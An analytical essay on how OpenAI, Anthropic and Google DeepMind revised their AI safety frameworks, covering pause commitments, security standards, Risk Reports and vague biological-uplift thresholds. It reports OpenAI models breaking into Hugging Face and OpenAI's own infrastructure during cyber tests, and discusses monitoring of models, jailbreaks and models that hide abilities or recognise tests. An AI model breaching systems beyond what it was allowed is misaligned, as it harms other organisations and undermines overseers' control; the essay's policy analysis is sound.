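OpenAI's change to its rule for releasing a model is harder to classify. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would repeat its capability tests with the model's safeguards in place and release the model only if it scored medium or below. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse can do badly on the test and still help a user who finds a jailbreak. Under Version 2, staff measure how well each safeguard works, and OpenAI can release the model if the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This should produce better evidence, but it gives the company more freedom to decide how much protection is enough.

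*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's early review, judged version 2 to be more sensibly structured and much better at dealing with the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions inside the company. But the new text did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the reviewer did not consider it much of a commitment.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in 2026

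In July, during cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

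These two events led to the 18 August announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses the milder word "evolve" but also calls for an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

By then OpenAI had already tightened its practice. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release, and it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Staff had to isolate any program that runs code written by a model, and many Astra projects remained on hold until they met the new security standard.

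The new monitoring rules are more specific than anything comparable in version 2, which lists monitoring as one of several possible safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of any reinforcement learning or testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

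OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes tighten its own rules even when doing so takes considerable computing power. The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI extended the monitoring only after its models had broken into another company.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by 18 November 2026, three months after the announcement. In the meantime it applied the April 2025 version to Astra. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, and two days later it published its overview of current safety practice.

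In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. The same text required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI discussed the safeguards for Astra in its September post, which may satisfy the requirement, since version 2 does not say where the company must specify them.

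Still, a safety rule is weaker in a blog post than in a framework, because a post describes what the company does now. OpenAI could later relax the monitoring without revising the framework or recording the change in its log. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* therefore proposes judging the next version by whether it makes these emergency safeguards permanent requirements.

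### How to tell learning from weakening

The case for allowing revisions is strong. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds "speculative" when it published them. Without revisions, one of the two ways for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical risk level for cyberattacks would still require the ability to break all software. Stelling and colleagues also accept that some of the weakened commitments may have been badly calibrated from the start.

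But this argument applies only to revisions that a company explains. All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, which let a company change its approach if it explains the changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026 as proof that a company can give extensive reasons even for a major retreat. Explaining a change does not make a weaker rule safer, but it lets outsiders challenge the company's reasoning.

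A complete change log, including the changes that loosen a rule, would help most. Critics could use OpenAI's log to challenge the removal of persuasion from its framework on the company's own terms, but readers had to compare two long documents to notice the change to audits. OpenAI once required an internal summary of the evidence for and against each change, and it could also publish such summaries.

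Stelling and colleagues warn that unexplained changes to a framework are especially hard to interpret when they come close to an important release. A company has less opportunity to fit a new threshold to its next model's results if it announces the threshold before testing the model. If safety requires a sudden change, the company can assess the same model under both the old and new versions and publish both conclusions. If the model crossed the old biology threshold but not the new one, outsiders would know that the revision had spared the company from adding safeguards, and could ask what evidence justified it.

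Readers can judge a revision partly by comparing the new rule with the old one. In 2023, OpenAI gave a doubling of computing efficiency as an example of the fully autonomous AI research that would make a model Critical. In version 2 of its framework, one sign of Critical is that AI progress runs five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. People can disagree about whether the new threshold is too high, but it has a number and a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind could make its revision easier to judge by publishing an estimate of how fast AI research now advances compared with 2020–2024.

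## How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this with a narrower promise that depends on what its competitors do. This changed whether Anthropic has to stop, whereas Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI mostly changed when they must act on a danger and how much they must do about it.

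### The commitment from 2023 to 2025

GovAI explains that the original commitment required adequate safeguards before Anthropic's models reached the next AI Safety Level. The commitment remained in the next three versions of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a first-of-its-kind public commitment": if a model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would neither train nor release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

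Anthropic loosened several rules around its commitment to pause. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and reported some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer that the 2023 policy required, a margin for how much further a model could grow before it became dangerous.

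Version 2.0, published the same month, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed buffer. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods, and nobody could yet confidently predict the right buffer. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders know about the lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, but in both cases the company relaxed a rule after falling short of it.

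Early signs that a model could copy itself and operate on its own had been one of the triggers for ASL-3. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic only had to respond to such signs by testing the model further and preparing stronger safeguards sooner.

In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It argued that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded them to ASL-3 less than two months later. Anthropic still had to check that an ASL-3 model did not need ASL-4.

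Anthropic had not yet written most of the ASL-4 safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy specified that ASL-4 security would protect a model's weights against theft by states, and left the rest for a future update. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. Until then, its commitment to pause at the higher levels depended on requirements it had not written.

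If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to continue without pausing, as long as it reduced the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime.

### The security change of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which thieves the company must be able to stop. Before version 2.2, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees who work for a foreign government or act under its pressure. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

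Anthropic gave two reasons in its change log. On weapons, it said the danger at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any question. Few employees would be able to steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. On AI research, Anthropic mainly feared that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

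The argument about weapons does not account for what a thief might do with the weights. An employee who published them online would give everyone access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after learning of it, but it could not recall published weights. The argument is stronger if the employee passes the weights to a single buyer.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons, but outsiders still cannot tell whether its security already met the earlier wording. If it did, the amendment made little practical difference. If it did not, then without the amendment Anthropic would have had to strengthen its security before the release or rely on interim measures.

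### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic calls the industry recommendations its "north star" but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Many of its former requirements for future models are now among these recommendations.

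| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only for "highly capable" models, in two competitive situations |
| Future safeguards | A safety level for each threshold, defined before a model reaches it | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the industry |
| Theft by states | Protection required for models that dramatically accelerate AI research | Protection recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research projects on security |
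| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | A capability for continued study, without a threshold | Absent from the table of thresholds |
| Regular publications | Key materials on tests and releases | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a convincing case for safety, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by how much they could speed up AI research. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model whose main danger is that it helps experts design new biological weapons. It promises instead to extend its ASL-3 protections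 to more uses and to send recommendations to policymakers.

Anthropic also substantially changed its commitment on protecting models from theft by states. Version 2.2 required security against state-level thieves for any model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 3.0 recommends roughly this standard to all developers, but Anthropic itself commits to "moonshot" projects that explore unusual ways to achieve extreme security. It can complete such a project even if the method turns out not to work.

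Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with safety arguments because it found the lists "overly rigid" for future models. A list can force a company to install a control that turns out to be useless, but outsiders can check whether a listed safeguard is missing. Safety arguments are harder to check because competent readers can disagree about how strong they are. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

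Anthropic kept its existing protections. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards whatever other companies do, and it kept the threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channels for staff complaints and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures. A new clause commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if the cost would be similar or lower, though not necessarily to delaying a model in the meantime.

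The announcement of version 3.0 explains the change to the pause commitment at length but does not mention that the thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the general commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so these statements express an attitude more than a duty. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, apparently the latest, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and lets a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

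### Anthropic's collective-action argument

A collective-action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all took some precaution, but anyone who takes it alone pays the cost and gets little of the benefit. Anthropic argued that a pause in AI development had become a problem of this kind. Its argument, drawn from the policy and the announcement that accompanied it, runs as follows:

1. The overall risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
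2. If one developer paused to build safeguards, others would continue with weaker ones.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to achieve the safeguards that more dangerous models need.
5. Governments are not close to requiring those safeguards of everyone.

Anthropic concludes that a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe, and that it should therefore promise what it can achieve by itself and campaign for the rest.

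Anthropic is right that risk depends on all developers, but how much one company can reduce it depends on the danger. If four companies each run an independent 1% risk per year of losing control of a model, with catastrophic results, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 3.9%. If one company eliminates its share, the chance falls to about 3.0%, even if the others change nothing. But if the four companies sell equally helpful models to weapon-makers and one withdraws, the weapon-makers can use another company's model. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

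**Whether others would continue.** Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It also said its original policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, which suggests that competitors sometimes follow. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a model. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 followed a security incident at OpenAI itself, so it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a pause at Anthropic.

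Whether a company that pauses would fall behind depends largely on the length of the pause. In November 2026, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

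The delay is evidence that Anthropic can pause briefly without an agreement among its competitors. But a pause under the old policy could have lasted much longer. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave itself until July 2027 to complete a broad set of security improvements. If it had to stop training until work on that scale was complete, it could lose more than a year. It could still use its existing models for safety research in the meantime, but it would lose access to the newest systems.

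Anthropic's example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to build alone comes from the research organisation RAND, which ranks protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL5 should stop the most capable state attackers in their highest-priority operations. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. This is good evidence against promising SL5, but it is less relevant to the roughly SL4 protection that Anthropic recommends for models that automate AI research.

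Anthropic has also changed its estimate of what is feasible. In May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that it could run isolated networks within one or two years. By October it planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future. These systems are only part of what it would need to protect, but the change suggests that a company can misjudge how difficult a safeguard is before trying to build it.

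In February Anthropic acknowledged the new laws in California, New York and the European Union but wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. It added that ambiguous test results made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Laws that require a company to publish a framework do not solve the problem Anthropic describes, because they do not make all developers install the same safeguards.

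Even someone who accepts all five premises could prefer a narrower change. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and set it aside only with evidence that a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Instead, under version 3.0, the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has evidence that it has a clear lead or that its competitors are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack "enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". In those cases, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

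Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for that choice, because outsiders would have found such a weakening harder to notice. It also dropped the commitment to pause before it reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. That threshold alone therefore probably would not have forced a pause.

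### Trust in voluntary commitments

Critics question the value of a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. This worries them more than the latest models do. Anthropic had encouraged outsiders to rely on its policy. In version 2.2, it described the policy as a public commitment and claimed that it helped the company meet the promises it had made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024.

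The change is in tension with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to proceed with a model that falls short of the company's own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained its new approach in detail, as the Seoul text requires. But that text also describes what companies should do when adequate safeguards are impossible, the situation Anthropic now fears.

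In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He mainly objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good. He sympathises with the claim that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

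His criticism is slightly too broad, since the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections does apply to releases. It is fair for more dangerous models, because chief executives and officers who want to continue can approve their own company's reasoning. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also identifies the softer promises he considers most important: the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a major advance.

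Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, listed dropping the unilateral commitment to pause among the choices that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the model Mythos, filtering strictly for biological risks and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

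Amodei's examples are better reasons to trust Anthropic's present leaders than to do without a commitment, because a commitment matters most when leaders change or safety becomes more expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The November delay is evidence of willingness, but Version 3.0 removed much of the requirement, which Amodei now wants legislation to impose.

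### What the Risk Reports add

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and combines evidence about their abilities and safeguards. Anthropic published the first with version 3.0 of its policy, which requires each report to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its marginal risk small.

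Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how this works for misaligned models. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. Other claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

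Readers can therefore challenge a specific claim and see which conclusion depends on it. This was difficult when Anthropic mainly reported whether a model had passed a threshold. But the policy sets no limit on how much risk benefits can justify. Showing that Anthropic has underestimated a risk therefore gives the company a reason to reconsider, but does not require it to stop.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical about this part of the policy, because the 186-page August report disclosed much that Anthropic could have kept private, including some alarming mistakes. He adds that this holds only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst. METR has questioned the methodology of the Risk Reports but agrees that the risk is low.

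### The Roadmap after eight months

Anthropic reports that its old policy pushed teams to finish safeguards, as the company had hoped. For example, it developed more accurate classifiers because it could not launch a model without ASL-3 protections.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to have the same effect through public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and does not treat them as hard commitments. It must report missed goals, but missing one does not stop a release. Anthropic has also promised to try not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot achieve it.

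The results come from the company's own records, in Anthropic (2026) and the archive Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin research projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Met; follow-up work finished later than first planned |
| Analyse how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met; no further goal set |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met |
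| Check that models follow Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

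The work on jailbreaks is the clearest success. Anthropic already ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and wanted an internal method that performed at least as well as all the participants together. It built an automated system and tested it against the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew one. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks to months.

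The original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons. Anthropic itself judged the result, and has promised a more detailed account. Still, it had set a measurable target months in advance and reached it almost three months early. This is good evidence that a company can make progress on a safeguard without tying it to a launch.

The policy goal was easier to satisfy. Anthropic decided that its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, met the requirement for a set of ambitious proposals. The framework calls for developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The Roadmap did not define "ambitious", so readers can disagree about whether these proposals qualify.

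The security projects fell behind their first schedule. One was a prototype of the company's main systems under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for its first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. By October, Anthropic considered the substantive parts broadly complete, although it had done little on the physical security controls in the original plan. It had also completed a second prototype, which checks that a model's output comes from the right set of weights, and was running it on its own systems. The delay looks like a reasonable choice between two safety projects, and Anthropic explained it before the deadline passed.

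The retired goal is harder to assess. It concerned Claude's Constitution, a public document about how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had planned to inspect a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, and to test its alignment arguments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did both, but the tests were less extensive than planned. It stopped the routine inspections because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

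That is a sensible reason to end the inspections but not the tests, on which Anthropic had fallen short. Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, after the target date, while it considered which alignment goals would be more effective. This left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas, though Anthropic did promise to keep the public Constitution up to date.

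On the same day, Anthropic added goals in policy and security. One policy goal is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Anthropic can meet it by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided against one. Another policy goal, a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, is due a month earlier.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, but its target for improving security across the company is July 2027. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed protection against theft by states before Anthropic trained or deployed it. Under the current policy, Anthropic can proceed before the security work is finished unless one of the policy's two conditions for delay applies.

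## What threshold terms such as "significant uplift" leave open

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause but kept its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A threshold is only useful if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. The companies define their thresholds with words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which they can apply strictly or loosely without changing the text.

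### Three biological thresholds compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for models that would help people without specialist expertise make chemical or biological weapons. To decide whether a test result meets the threshold, a company has to settle whose ability it is measuring, what it compares the model with, which task the person must complete, how large the improvement must be, and how likely and severe the resulting harm is.

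| Quantity | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Compared with what | Not in the wording | Tools available in 2021 | Not in the wording |
| On which task | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known threat | "Reference scenarios" |
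| By how much | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them | "Uplift" |
| Severity of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not in the wording | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Probability of harm | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The first column follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 wording, and Anterola and colleagues quote version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1.

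OpenAI is the most specific about what uplift is measured against. Its baseline predates the first widely used chatbots, so a model's uplift cannot shrink because competing models improve. Neither Anthropic's sentence nor Google DeepMind's gives a baseline, although Anterola and colleagues record "without generative AI" as the baseline for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, and the company may use the same one for biology.

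The thresholds also cover different tasks. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's includes deploying the weapon, so a model that helped with creation but not deployment could meet OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind relies on its reference scenarios to define the task, and it describes the people a model might help in terms of their resources, which may have little to do with their skill.

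The largest gap in these terms is how much improvement they require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI means a model that would enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. If 100,000 novices tried, the first reading would mean ten successes and the second 100,000.

Google DeepMind comes closest to mentioning a risk tolerance, because "expected harm" combines probability with severity, but it puts no number on "severe". Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in all twelve companies they assessed, scoring each below 25% on defining the risk it will accept. A company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders then have trouble scrutinising it or noticing if the company later accepts more risk.

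### One trial and five verdicts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

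The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models either reducing the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Low completion rates also limited what the researchers could learn from each task separately, so they pooled all five in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. It estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The two intervals happen to have the same upper end.)

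Suppose a company has only this trial and must decide whether its model gives "significant" help.

| Reading of "significant" | Result in the trial | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| More people complete the core tasks than chance would explain | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without (P = 0.759) | No |
| More people succeed at one of the tasks than chance would explain | 79.7% against 62.5% at growing cells, among those who attended throughout (P = 0.025) | Yes |
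| The model probably helps at least a little | 85.5% probability that the ratio exceeds 1 | Yes |
| The best estimate is at least a doubling | 1.42 | No |
| The data cannot exclude a doubling | Interval reaches 2.62 | Yes, as a precaution |

Some of these readings are weaker than others. The second could be met by chance, because the researchers tested four tasks individually. If models made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would still produce a P value of 0.025 or lower about 10% of the time. The cell result also falls just short of significance (P = 0.059) when the analysis includes people who dropped out. The third reading would apply to almost any useful reference book. The fifth suits a precautionary designation, but a company using it would treat more models as dangerous if it ran smaller trials, because smaller trials give wider intervals.

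A company could also count partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Someone who gets further before failing has been helped in the ordinary sense, which could satisfy Anthropic's "significantly help". OpenAI's wording would be harder to satisfy, because the help must enable the novice to create the threat.

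The choice of participants also matters. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a "basic relevant technical background", so a company that applied it strictly would exclude part of this sample.

The trial could understate the danger because the participants had four hours of training in using language models, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the researchers simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a whole project.

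Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may learn hands-on skills more easily by watching than by reading. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on such "tacit knowledge" as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite an extremist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. This case shows that the need for such skills does not stop everyone, but it reveals little about how many others tried and failed. The low completion rates in the trial are better evidence about typical novices than about an unusually determined one.

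### From a ratio to expected harm

Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, it would not settle how much risk a model adds. Anterola and colleagues propose to express misuse thresholds in terms of expected harm:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In this example, everything except the ratios is invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected harm without the model is then 20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year. The model multiplies the success probability by the pooled ratio from the trial, and it may also lead more people to try.

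| Ratio | Expected deaths a year, 20 attempts | Expected deaths a year, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end) | 14.8 (5.2 fewer) | 29.6 (9.6 more) |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 28.4 (8.4 more) | 56.8 (36.8 more) |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 52.4 (32.4 more) | 104.8 (84.8 more) |

If a company tolerates ten additional expected deaths a year, the model is acceptable under the best estimate with 20 attempts but far exceeds the tolerance with 40. At the upper end of the interval, it exceeds the tolerance with either number of attempts. A company that tolerates 100 deaths would accept the model in all six cases. The trial can narrow down the ratio, but it cannot establish how many people will try, how many a weapon would kill, or how many expected deaths are too many.

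The company also needs a rule for whether to use the best estimate of the ratio or the upper end of its interval. The best estimate is suitable for estimating expected harm most accurately, since harm rises in proportion to the ratio. But a company that promises to act unless it can rule out a danger has to use the upper end. None of the three thresholds specifies which to use.

Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm that would follow. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold before Google DeepMind's. The biological thresholds differ in a similar way, because Google DeepMind needs all three terms of the formula and OpenAI can decide from evidence about capability.

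### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic had already run its own uplift trial of the model, on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, access to the model multiplied participants' performance by 2.53.

That is close to the upper end of the interval from the later trial, but Hong and colleagues compared the shares of people who succeeded at laboratory tasks, while Anthropic compared levels of performance. A person can perform much better on a task and still not finish it. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 10% to 25% and a rise from 38% to 95% are both 2.5-fold increases, but only the second ends close to full marks.

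The essay describes the result as "enough to trigger" Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic calls applying them "a precautionary decision" that followed from the model's improving performance on evaluations. If "significantly" meant at least a doubling of performance, a measured ratio of 2.53 would have justified announcing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied the protections without drawing that conclusion, so either its standard was higher or it did not think this kind of test could show whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the threshold's wording allows both explanations.

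### How Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for models that would help skilled teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2026 this threshold also used the words "significantly help".

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged problems with both thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote its statement that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower one. Anthropic also wrote that if the wording of the higher threshold was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. It nevertheless decided that Opus 4.7 did not pass the higher threshold, arguing that a literal reading "does not map on to the safety risks that our RSP focuses on", and said it expected to revise the text.

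Anthropic did so in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May.

| Quantity | Wording in April 2026 | Wording since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | "Threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Compared with what | Not in the wording | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
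| On which task | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process, from design to deployment |
| By how much | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide |
| Severity of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new text is much more specific. It has a baseline and a recognisable team, and it replaces an adjective with a comparison. Experts can at least argue about whether the team could do without the specialist. Anthropic also lowered the required severity of harm, which makes the threshold stricter in that respect.

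But the new wording raises the amount of help a model must give to meet the threshold. A model that doubled a specialist's productivity or prevented half of a team's mistakes might help a great deal without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of that month, the company's models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold.

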